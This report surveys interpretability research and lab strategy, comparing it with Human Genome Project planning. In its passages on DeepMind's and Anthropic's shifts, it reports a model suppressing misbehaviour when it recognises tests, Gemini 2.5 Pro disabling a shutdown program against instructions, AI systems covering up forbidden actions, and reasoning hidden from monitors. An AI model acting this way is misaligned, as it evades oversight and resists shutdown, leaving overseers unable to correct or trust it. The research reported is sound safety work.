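Anthropic's researchers have explained predictions in a commercial model using *transcoders*, close relatives of sparse autoencoders. A transcoder takes the activation entering part of a layer and predicts that part's output using a few entries from a large dictionary, so it can replace that part of the model. In the version Anthropic used, an entry can also contribute directly to later layers.

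Researchers then draw an *attribution graph* for one prompt. Each point is an active dictionary entry, and each line shows how much one entry contributed to another. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives the example of asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Entries for Dallas contributed to entries for Texas, which contributed to the answer, Austin.

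The graphs gave the team satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and even those graphs captured only part of the computation. Anthropic said people needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

A transcoder may also produce the right output through a different computation from the original model's. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that its dictionary is much wider than the layer it replaces, so it can carry out computations that the layer could not. When they trained transcoders on their small model, the number of entries in use rose almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary, and further tests confirmed that many of the extra entries were finer divisions of existing ones.

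At first, their method also gave more accurate predictions for the same number of active parts. But the comparison favoured it, because they had trained it to match the model's final output, while the transcoders had been trained to match each layer. When they trained both for the same goal, their method no longer had a clear lead, though the transcoders still did worse under conditions that differed from their training.

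### Models with few connections

OpenAI's researchers tried making the model itself easier to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained language models with most weights forced to zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything a model did not need for a simple task, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close quoted text in a computer program.

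The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction error. When the team instead deleted a circuit and kept the rest of the model, performance collapsed. The circuits were therefore both necessary and sufficient for the tasks.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

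OpenAI's team estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of the same ability. Training that takes one day for an ordinary model would take between 100 days and almost three years on the same computers. The team also had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

Companies are therefore unlikely to build their main products this way. The team suggested training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that convert the activations of one into those of the other. Researchers could then study the more readable sparse model to learn about the ordinary one, but they would have to show that both compute the same way.

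### The fullest accounts so far

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka observe that most research covers only parts of the goal of reverse-engineering a network. Researchers have come closest to a complete account with networks that do one narrow task. Barez and colleagues cite Nanda and colleagues (2023), who studied modular addition in a network that added two numbers and gave the remainder after division by 113.

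The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 o'clock is at 270 degrees and 5 hours is a turn of 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network adds angles this way on several circles at once, each turning at a different rate, and combines the results.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing rates from the network. Removing the rates in the account ruined the network's answers, while removing all the others did no harm. The account covers the network's whole behaviour, though it explains what the middle layer computes better than how individual neurons compute it. But the network does only one task, which has a neat mathematical solution, while language models do a great many.

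Bushnaq and colleagues covered a much more varied network far less thoroughly. They split almost all of its working weights and had another language model label each of 10,000 pieces in about eight words. The labels were sometimes wrong or incomplete. For example, the labels for two pieces left out that they were mainly active near the start of a text. The team then traced a few predictions by hand.

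In one of these, the model was given "The princess lost" and assigned "her" a probability of 59 percent as the next word. The team found 150 pieces that mattered and traced the two strongest pathways, but did not try to explain the rest. One pathway carries the information that a princess is female, and the other responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely.

Six pieces from these pathways were enough to raise the probability of "her" to 90 percent, but when the team searched for the worst way to set the other pieces, it fell below 0.05 percent. With the full 150 pieces, the same test lowered it only to 44 percent. The six pieces can produce the answer, but they leave out most of what the model does to produce it, including how it suppresses competing predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same fault, because few researchers test them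 this way.

The team also used what it had learned to rewrite one piece so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face. This worked, but a standard retraining method with 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. The researchers had picked this task because the model seemed to have pieces devoted to emoticons.

A more basic limitation is that nobody can use an attribution graph to calculate the model's output. The graph shows how strongly one piece influenced another on a particular input, but calculating the output would require knowing how the pieces combine inside each neuron, which the team has only begun to study.

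### A pilot and a fivefold target

These teams each chose their own models, examples and measures of success, which makes their results hard to compare. A pilot like those of 1988 could fix all three in advance. The version here is a suggestion, not an existing plan.

Laboratories in the million-base pilots had to sequence one unbroken stretch, so they could not skip the difficult parts. In a similar trial on a neural network, an outside group could randomly select predictions the network makes on ordinary text, and the team would have to explain every one. At least two teams should work on the same complete language model with different methods.

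The table below applies the committee's fivefold gain to each thing a pilot might measure. For the quality measures, it divides the unexplained share by five, because an explained share that is already 25 percent cannot rise fivefold.

| Measure | Recent figure | After a fivefold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 28 million weights split (Bushnaq and colleagues, 2026) | 140 million |
| Rise in prediction error with only the necessary parts | 0.23 (Bushnaq and colleagues, 2026) | 0.05 |
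| Predictions without a satisfying account | About 75 percent of the prompts Anthropic tried | 15 percent |
| Computing | More than a quarter of the model's own training (Bushnaq and colleagues, 2026) | More than a twentieth |
| Human time | A few hours for a partial account of one short prompt (Anthropic) | Under an hour |

A pilot could require a large gain in just one of the five measures, as Olson's test for genome research did, because nobody should expect all five gains at once. But it should also require that the other four do not get worse. Otherwise a team could reach a larger model by dropping a requirement, or save time by accepting unchecked labels.

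The pilot would also need a definition of "satisfying". One option is to give the account to people who did not produce it and ask them to predict the effects of deleting certain parts or editing certain weights. An account would pass if their predictions were right and it also survived a search for damaging combinations, with the number of search steps fixed beforehand. Each team should also repeat its decomposition from a different random start.

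Even a successful pilot would use a model far smaller than the largest ones. A trillion weights is about 36,000 times as many as 28 million, a gap of between six and seven successive fivefold increases. Biologists faced a similar gap in 1988, when the human genome was 20,000 times longer than the longest stretch of human DNA anyone had sequenced. But they could divide the work by giving different clones to different laboratories.

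Researchers may not be able to divide a network so easily. Bushnaq and colleagues trained all their pieces together against the model's final output, while Cao and colleagues' method can decompose one matrix at a time. To test whether the work can be divided, two teams in a pilot could each decompose half of a model, then check whether the joined halves still reproduce its behaviour.

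## What research groups have chosen: full explanation, better methods or immediate uses

Several of the people who now disagree about how interpretability should proceed co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* in January 2025. The group included Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind, and Lee Sharkey and Lucius Bushnaq, both then at the safety laboratory Apollo Research. They thought the field needed both conceptual and practical improvements to its methods before it could deliver many of its benefits. The first of their three steps is decomposition, or dividing the network into parts, so a bad division undermines the description and testing that follow.

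Less than two years later, Nanda's and Lindsey's teams had moved to work that could be used sooner. Sharkey and Bushnaq had gone on to parameter decomposition, a method meant to fix the first step.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping for a way to make any activation readable. In March 2025, after detectors built on the autoencoders' features did worse than simple probes, the team decided to put less work into the method. That December it announced that it had also given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained both decisions in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

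They regret how they measured progress. In 2024 they mostly tried to reduce the error of a dictionary's reconstructions while keeping few entries active, but they did not know how low the error had to be or what lowering it would let anyone do. The genome project's managers had a more useful number, the price of sequencing a base, which they could multiply by 3 billion to see whether they could afford to start.

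The team learned more by testing the dictionaries on practical tasks. The comparison with probes largely contradicted the team's prediction that readable entries would help a detector work on unfamiliar data. Attempts to use dictionaries to remove knowledge from a model also went poorly. But dictionaries did help researchers find things they had not thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has stored facts about. The team concluded that the method was useful, but not enough to justify how much the field was investing in it.

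The new programme aims to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Researchers pick a problem that matters for this preparation, then measure their progress on a *proxy task*, a test on today's models that stands in for the real problem. The team wants results within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years.

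Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The rate had dropped to 0 percent because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team derived a vector for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. The model then misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this vector.

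The example shows that researchers can do something useful with very partial understanding. The 8 percent figure is less certain, because subtracting an arrow may disturb other things in the model. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say a core difficulty is checking that the new behaviour is not just a side effect of the intervention.

In another case, the team studied Gemini 2.5 Pro without looking inside the model. It was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been told that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when explicitly instructed not to resist. The team read its written reasoning and guessed that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added an instruction that shutdown took priority over the maths, the model always complied.

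The team gives several reasons for doubting that full explanation is close. The errors in dictionaries show no sign of going away. When researchers delete one component, others often compensate, which hides what the deleted one did. Models also now work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so there is more to explain. Models designed to be readable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to replace ordinary ones. Robert Wiblin, introducing a September 2025 interview with Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, described the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead". The December post is milder, calling full reverse-engineering "one bet among several", but it says researchers should judge that bet by what it can do on real tasks.

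This affects small trials as well as big ones. Nanda, Engels and colleagues worry that toy models and tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small have quirks that will not carry over to large models, so they ask for a stronger justification for studying them. They also prefer to develop a new method only after finding a task on which the standard methods fail. Most work on parameter decomposition would have had trouble meeting these conditions when it began.

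One commenter on the post objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, and that a ten-year limit would have put off both men. In an appendix to the post, the team had already accepted that the most important insights might come from undirected exploration, and that some of the field should follow its curiosity. But the team expects that too many researchers will do so anyway because they enjoy it, and recommends checking after about two weeks whether an exploratory project is making progress. This advice is about where one more researcher would be most useful, which changes as others leave work on full explanation. It does not settle how many people should continue that work.

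### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's team began with something close to a staged plan. Olah (2023) explained in *Interpretability Dreams* that the team was focusing on superposition as a foundation and leaving the problem of scaling up for later. By 2024 the team had a method for dealing with superposition, the sparse autoencoder, and was applying it to Claude 3 Sonnet.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a large shift in the team's work. The team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes models' thinking at other levels of detail.

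Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic wants to find out why, and the answer often depends on what the model was computing when it acted.

The other is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, monitors will have to look at activations directly.

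Lindsey also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, whereas turning internal activity into text is proving tractable. One way to do this is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May. It replaces the sparse autoencoder's list of strengths with a passage of ordinary text:

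$$h \;\rightarrow\; \text{description} \;\rightarrow\; \hat{h}$$

One copy of the language model turns an activation $h$ into a description, and a second copy produces a reconstruction $\hat{h}$ from the description alone. Training adjusts both copies to make $\hat{h}$ close to $h$. If an activation encodes that the user is probably a nurse and the description leaves this out, the reconstruction error goes up, so training favours descriptions that mention it.

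This procedure does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the two copies could, for example, come to use a phrase to mean something other than its normal meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, they used the method to find cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this, and other techniques supported these findings. This is decent evidence for those cases but gives little assurance about descriptions that nobody has checked.

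Anthropic has a similar level of trust in tools that turn a model's activity into text. According to Lindsey, these tools are forming the basis of monitors the company already runs in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence. A user can get an answer about one activation without a list of the model's parts, so the tools could improve for years without bringing a complete list any closer.

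DeepMind's team recommended the pragmatic approach to other researchers when Anthropic was only beginning its own shift. Both teams now concentrate on nearer-term uses, so the case for the next researcher to join them is somewhat weaker than it was in 2025.

### The case for full explanation

Four days after DeepMind's post, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), as a personal opinion and not the view of OpenAI's team. Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by making it print messages. The programmer learns one small thing from each message, and the messages together can be misleading. With a proper debugger, the programmer can inspect the whole program and often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. The difference matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example that a model is honest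 or that it behaves well only until it has a chance not to.

Gao's other main argument is that a fix nobody understands may stop working on the next model without warning. Researchers who know why a fix works have a better chance of predicting when it will fail.

Gao agrees with DeepMind that researchers need feedback, but would get it from stricter tests of the explanations themselves. One such test replaces a model's activations with the values an explanation predicts, then checks whether the model still performs as well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests so far, which Gao takes as a sign of plenty of room to improve. Researchers use weaker tests in the meantime. The obstacle to adopting harder tests is partly social, because they make a researcher's results look less impressive.

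Researchers have made substantial progress on the weaker tests. In 2022 a team traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences about two named people to a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500 channels. In the sparse models that OpenAI trained in 2025, behaviours of roughly similar complexity needed about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person could often understand the circuit in a day. The comparison favours the newer work, as Gao partly acknowledges, because OpenAI trained those models to be readable, while the 2022 team had to work with GPT-2 as it was.

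The next target would be a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series. Gao expects that researchers would learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2 by studying it. The 1988 committee hoped for a similar progression, in which each round of projects would make a larger round possible. One commenter wants a stricter order, in which researchers fully understand one-layer models before moving to two layers and then four. Gao does not ask for that, and supports Anthropic's less rigorous work on large models alongside work on small ones.

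Another commenter thinks full understanding is unattainable because a large model contains more detail than any person can take in. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If researchers settle for answers that are merely more reliable, the commenter sees little reason to call the work ambitious.

Biologists look up the parts of the human sequence they need, without knowing all of it by heart. A complete catalogue of a neural network might be harder to use one entry at a time, because deleting one component can change what the others do, whereas a base stays the same whatever the rest of the genome contains. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants certainty, but an incomplete account could still help researchers catch faults that simpler tools miss.

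A third commenter defends the ambitious goal by pointing to a limit of the pragmatic one. If developers train a model until a monitor stops raising alarms, they may make the problem undetectable to the monitor without fixing it. A deeper explanation might let them find and correct the cause.

### Starting from neurons

Parameter decomposition and sparse autoencoders are both based on the assumption that researchers need to find better units than neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they mostly do not. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped discover some of the early circuits that led the field to believe better units were needed.

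One of those circuits was in the image model InceptionV1, where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination, and that the network was therefore never storing the car that way. The model's last layer had also looked like a jumble, but when Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to the architecture and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

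The essay counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. In its rough figures from early checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of these sides had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

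Part of the change comes from a broader definition of what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it responded to unrelated things. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds.

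This could be consistent with the study of Claude 3 Sonnet in which most dictionary features had no closely matching neuron, because neurons could have clear functions that differ from the features a sparse autoencoder learns. But even after naming what each neuron responds to, researchers would still have to explain how thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

As part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose neurons by what activated each one and what it added to the output, with no extra training. These neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. Because neurons are already part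 of the model, these results weaken the case for waiting until somebody finds better units.

The idea has attracted commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire is confident that people can build the tools to understand AI systems. It sees the timing as an open question, but believes people can build them before companies widely deploy superintelligent models.

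### The options of 1988

No interpretability researcher appears to have argued for staging the work like the Human Genome Project. The comparison below is therefore this report's own, and the researchers it describes might not accept it. In 1988 the committee could recommend sequencing at once with existing methods, improving the methods and running pilots, or letting the sequence accumulate from ordinary research.

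| Position | Closest option in 1988 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Start at once with existing methods | Needs no large production centre, and nobody has agreed what would count as finished |
| Gao, and the groups working on parameter decomposition | Improve methods and run pilots | No agreed point at which full production would begin |
| DeepMind and Anthropic since their shifts | None | The results do not have to add up to a full account |

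DeepMind's and Anthropic's choice looks a little like leaving genome sequencing to ordinary research, but that option depended on separate results adding up to a full sequence. A biologist who sequenced a gene to study one disease could deposit the result in a data bank, where it became part of the human sequence. The vector that suppressed test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't contribute to a full account of the model in the same way, and researchers may have to derive a new vector for the next model.

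The two teams do develop methods, but their aim is not to build better ones for a later full account. DeepMind's team says it would welcome a complex method from ambitious research if the method did better on an important task. A tool that never led to a complete account would be just as welcome if it worked equally well.

Neither team is simply waiting, and DeepMind's recommends waiting only when today's models are too limited to test the problem well. Researchers would then be waiting for what they study to change, which biologists in 1988 had no reason to do.

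## When postponing the full job pays

Waiting for cheaper methods saves money, but it does not necessarily bring the finish forward. A small calculation shows when it does. (The calculation is this reference's own. The 1988 committee published nothing like it.)

Suppose a job has 3 billion units that cost $1 each, and a funder provides $200 million a year. These are roughly the committee's figures for the human genome. If the price stays at $1, the job takes 15 years and costs $3 billion.

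Now suppose the price falls fivefold every five years, whatever the project does. After $t$ years, a dollar buys $5^{t/5}$ units. A project that starts in year $s$ and stops in year $T$ produces

$$\int_s^T 200 \times 5^{t/5}\,dt \;=\; \frac{200}{0.322}\left(5^{T/5}-5^{s/5}\right)\ \text{million units}$$

where 0.322 is one-fifth of the natural logarithm of 5. The project is finished when this reaches 3,000 million, which happens when $5^{T/5} = 5^{s/5} + 4.83$. A later start makes the right-hand side larger, so it always means a later finish.

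A project that starts at once takes about 5.5 years and costs $1.10 billion. One that waits five years finishes after 7.1 years, including the wait, and costs $420 million. Waiting saves about $680 million but delays the result by 1.6 years. The funder should start at once if having the result a year earlier is worth more than about $400 million.

This assumes that the funder cannot save unspent money from one year to the next. A project that had saved five years' funding could easily pay for all 3 billion units in year five, when they would cost $600 million, but laboratories would have to do the whole job in that one year.

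The answer also depends on why the price falls.

| What lowers the price fivefold in five years | Start at once | Wait five years |
|---|---|---|
| Progress elsewhere | 5.5 years, $1.10 billion | 7.1 years, $420 million |
| Spending the whole budget on better methods | 15 years, $3.00 billion | 8 years, $1.60 billion |
| Production itself | 5.5 years, $1.10 billion | 10.5 years, $1.10 billion |

Postponing production brings the finish forward only if spending that money on methods instead is what lowers the price. In that case, a project that produces from the first day pays $1 a unit to the end, while one that first spends $1 billion on methods can do the whole job for another $600 million, at 20 cents a unit. Five years is almost exactly the best time to switch from methods to production. If production itself lowers the price, because people get better with practice, waiting five years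 just delays the finish by five years.

The National Research Council committee reasoned as if spending on methods would matter most. It acknowledged that the necessary technology did not exist, and expected a focused effort on pilots and better methods to produce it. In the end, all three causes probably contributed. Companies sold better machines, the agencies paid for better methods, and the price fell more than fivefold after full production had begun.

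### Work that does not last

So far the calculation has assumed that everything the project produces is worth keeping. Suppose instead that the price falls because of progress elsewhere, and that in year five somebody shows that all the work so far is useless. By then the early starter has made about 2.5 billion units, five-sixths of the job, and has to start again. It finishes after 7.1 years, at the same time as the project that waited, but has spent $1.42 billion rather than $420 million.

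Partial losses also change the answer considerably.

| Share of the first five years' output discarded | Early starter finishes after | Lead over the project that waited | Extra cost per year gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 years | 1.6 years | $420 million |
| Half | 6.4 years | 0.7 years | $1.2 billion |
| Three-quarters | 6.8 years | 0.3 years | $2.8 billion |
| All | 7.1 years | None | No time gained |

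A funder willing to pay $420 million to have the result a year earlier might refuse to pay $2.8 billion. The funder therefore needs to know how much of the early work will last before deciding when to start.

A correctly read base stays correct, so later teams can reuse it. Celera followed a rival method but could still use the public project's sequence, and the team that completed the genome in 2022 kept more than 90 percent of what earlier teams had assembled. The mapping work was less durable, but mappers still kept the landmarks when they gave up their yeast clones, many of which joined unrelated pieces of DNA.

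A new method may make a list of features obsolete. Cammarata recalls that in Anthropic's 2023 study of a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 on a scale up to 14 for how easily a person could interpret it. Results like this persuaded many researchers to analyze models with learned dictionaries instead of neurons, but Cammarata now thinks they misread the evidence. The best-known example was a neuron that responded to both cats and cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

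Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's summary. If Cammarata is right, a full dictionary made in 2024 would have described a substitute for the model. His company is now building catalogues of neurons, which may need replacing if he is wrong.

Some results would hold under either outcome. If researchers delete a component and record how much the output changes, that measurement remains true of that model whatever anyone later decides about its parts. In that respect, it resembles the genome mappers' landmarks. A team that starts early could protect some of its work by publishing such measurements along with its list of features.

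### Where networks differ from genomes

How long a map stays useful depends partly on whether people agree about its units. Biologists did, but interpretability researchers are again debating whether to use neurons or learned features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in a Qwen language model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They conclude that the model's predictions depend mostly on a small number of strong activations.

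Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. One neuron adds the name "John", so it was active for both the Gospel of John and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper.

This dispute is a reason to wait before anyone pays for a full list of either kind. The wait could be short, though. Researchers already have a complete list of neurons, and if neurons turn out to be the right units, the remaining work is to explain what they do.

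The genome also had a recognizable end, so biologists in 1990 could calculate that they had sequenced about 0.2 percent of it. Nobody can calculate how much of a neural network has been understood in the same way. Cammarata thinks researchers can now understand most neurons, while Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work, according to Newsroom America. Both could be right because they are measuring different things.

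Without a total, a funder cannot work out what the full job would cost or how long it would take. That is a reason to postpone any commitment to full production, but not to postpone trials, since only trials are likely to produce an estimate.

The lack of an independent check for errors is another reason to wait. Biologists could check a sequence by repeating it, but two dictionaries for the same model can disagree without either being clearly wrong. Comparing results with those of human experts is not a safe substitute. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a test of AI agents on six problems for which people had already published explanations. The agents appeared to agree with the people, but closer examination showed that this agreement was a poor measure of their performance. Without a dependable check, a large project could repeat a mistake millions of times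 before anybody noticed, so it is better to develop the check first.

Human DNA also stayed the same while biologists worked on it, but AI companies replace their models within months. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 five months after its assessment of Claude Mythos 5. If each model stays current for five months, a budget of $200 million a year allows about $83 million per model, or less than 3 cents per unit for a job of 3 billion units. A unit price that starts at $1 and falls fivefold every five years would take about 11 years to fall that low. Until then, no project on that budget could finish describing a model before its replacement arrived.

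That strongly favours waiting, at least for a catalogue of one model. The case for waiting is weaker if much of the catalogue also applies to later models, which seems plausible when a company makes a new model by training an old one further. Methods carry over more easily than catalogues, so they are safer to fund early.

Being late could do more harm in AI interpretability than in genomics, and this is the only difference between them that favours starting early. If the human sequence had arrived two years later, biologists would have kept finding disease genes with maps, though more slowly. An explanation of how an AI system works could be worthless if it arrived two years later and the system had become dangerous in the meantime.

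But an early start helps only if it produces something useful in time. In the calculation, a project that starts at once and keeps all its work would meet a deadline in year six, while one that waits five years would miss it. Neither would meet a deadline in year three, when the early project would be about a third done. A third of the human sequence would still be useful, because it contains roughly a third of the genes and biologists can use each one separately. Examining a third of a network's parts might reveal a dangerous mechanism, but finding none would not show that the model was safe. The risk of being late is therefore a better reason to do work that is useful when incomplete, such as building the monitoring tools that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now favour, than to rush a full catalogue.

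### Problems that pilots miss

Supporters of an early start can reply that some problems appear only in production, so a project that waits will still run into them later.

There is good evidence in both fields that a small trial can understate the problems of the full job. If the trouble caused by repeats in a whole-genome shotgun grows roughly with the square of their number, as Phil Green argued, a trial on 1 percent of the genome would meet only one ten-thousandth of that trouble. In Anthropic's smallest dictionary, only 2 percent of the entries were dead, so a team that stopped there would have had little reason to expect 65 percent in the largest.

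Early production can also lower the price. In that case, a project that starts early finishes after 7.1 years even if it has to discard its first five years of output, while one that waits takes 10.5 years. The sequencing centres cut their costs fastest once they had large orders to fill. Interpretability researchers cannot yet count on this, because larger dictionaries have so far made each additional feature more expensive.

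This reply is strong enough to rule out simply waiting for better methods. It justifies attempting part of the job at full scale, with the expectation of throwing the result away. In the first year of the calculation, a project spends $200 million and does about 8 percent of the job. If that work exposes a fault that would have made all five years of work useless, the project saves the other $800 million. Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2024 dictionaries served much the same purpose, revealing the problems of scale at a small fraction of the cost of a full list. The reply gives much less support to continuing production once such a fault is known.

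### AI agents as researchers

Interpretability can get cheaper in a way that biology could not in 1988, because the systems under study can do some of the work. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of AI agents that propose explanations of how models work, run the experiments and check the results, while people set the aims. The agents have a library of 32 standard methods. In a test on reproducing 16 published papers, the system was more reliable than a general coding agent.

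In one case, the agents studied how Pythia-1B, a small language model, keeps facts separate from people's beliefs. If a model is told that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, it should be able to report both his belief and the true location, New Jersey. The agents found an attention head that mattered for questions about beliefs. When they switched it off, the model's accuracy on these questions fell from 86 to 34 percent, but the model still answered 71 percent of the questions about facts correctly.

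*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) gave ten agents a narrower job. Each agent received a concept, such as Portuguese text, and had to find the best match among the 131,072 features in a ready-made dictionary. The agent wrote test passages, compared the features that responded to them, and submitted one. The paper compared the agents' choices with features chosen by experts.

| Measure | Best agent | Expert choice |
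|---|---|---|
| Separates the concept from similar and unrelated text | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Pushes the model's output towards the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Overall score | 65.8 | 85.6 |

The agents were good at finding features that respond to the right text, but much worse at finding ones that change what the model does. They often misread their own measurements. Models with higher general ability tended to score higher, so later agents will probably do better without special effort from interpretability researchers.

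Agents can also label parts cheaply. Tigges and colleagues had agents describe neurons, and a language model given a description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is easy, though, because even a description that is far too broad can pass. In a harder test, the language model used the description to predict how active the neuron would be on each word. Substituting these predictions for a deleted neuron's activity repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from the deletion.

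Evidence on AI research in general suggests that this kind of labour will get cheaper quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of tasks, in skilled human time, that models complete with a 50 percent success rate. It finds that this length doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data and finds that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation, although the task lengths were less certain.

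METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested how much a better model helps people. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was a small pilot on one task, but it measured people's time directly.

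Suppose the price of interpretability work halved every 3.6 months. Nobody has measured such a price, and METR's task lengths are not prices, but this rate illustrates a very rapid fall. A project that started immediately would take about 19 months and cost $310 million. One that waited a year to start would finish only five weeks after the first and cost $130 million.

There are reasons to expect a slower fall. Agents reduce the human labour, but training a dictionary with a billion entries would still take an enormous amount of computing. Benchmarks may also exaggerate what models can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) takes estimates of the length of tasks models can complete, based on METR's chart, and compares them with what OpenAI and Google report from inside their companies. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the estimates are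 33 and 41 times too long.

Agents are also weakest at the kind of judgement that interpretability most needs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models improve fastest where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful. In June, METR (2026) had found that Claude Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR was uncertain about the newer Mythos 5.2, but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research.

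Whether neurons or features are the right units is one such judgement. Barez and colleagues have so far found no clear gains from giving interpretability agents today's mechanistic tools. If agents can produce labels far faster than anyone can check them, researchers should first use what they save to improve the checks.

The same automation speeds up the development of new models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR also estimates that AI's own research probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence on which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied most heavily.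 If agents halve the cost of describing a model but also halve the time before its replacement arrives, a funder with a fixed yearly budget is no closer to a full account of the current model.
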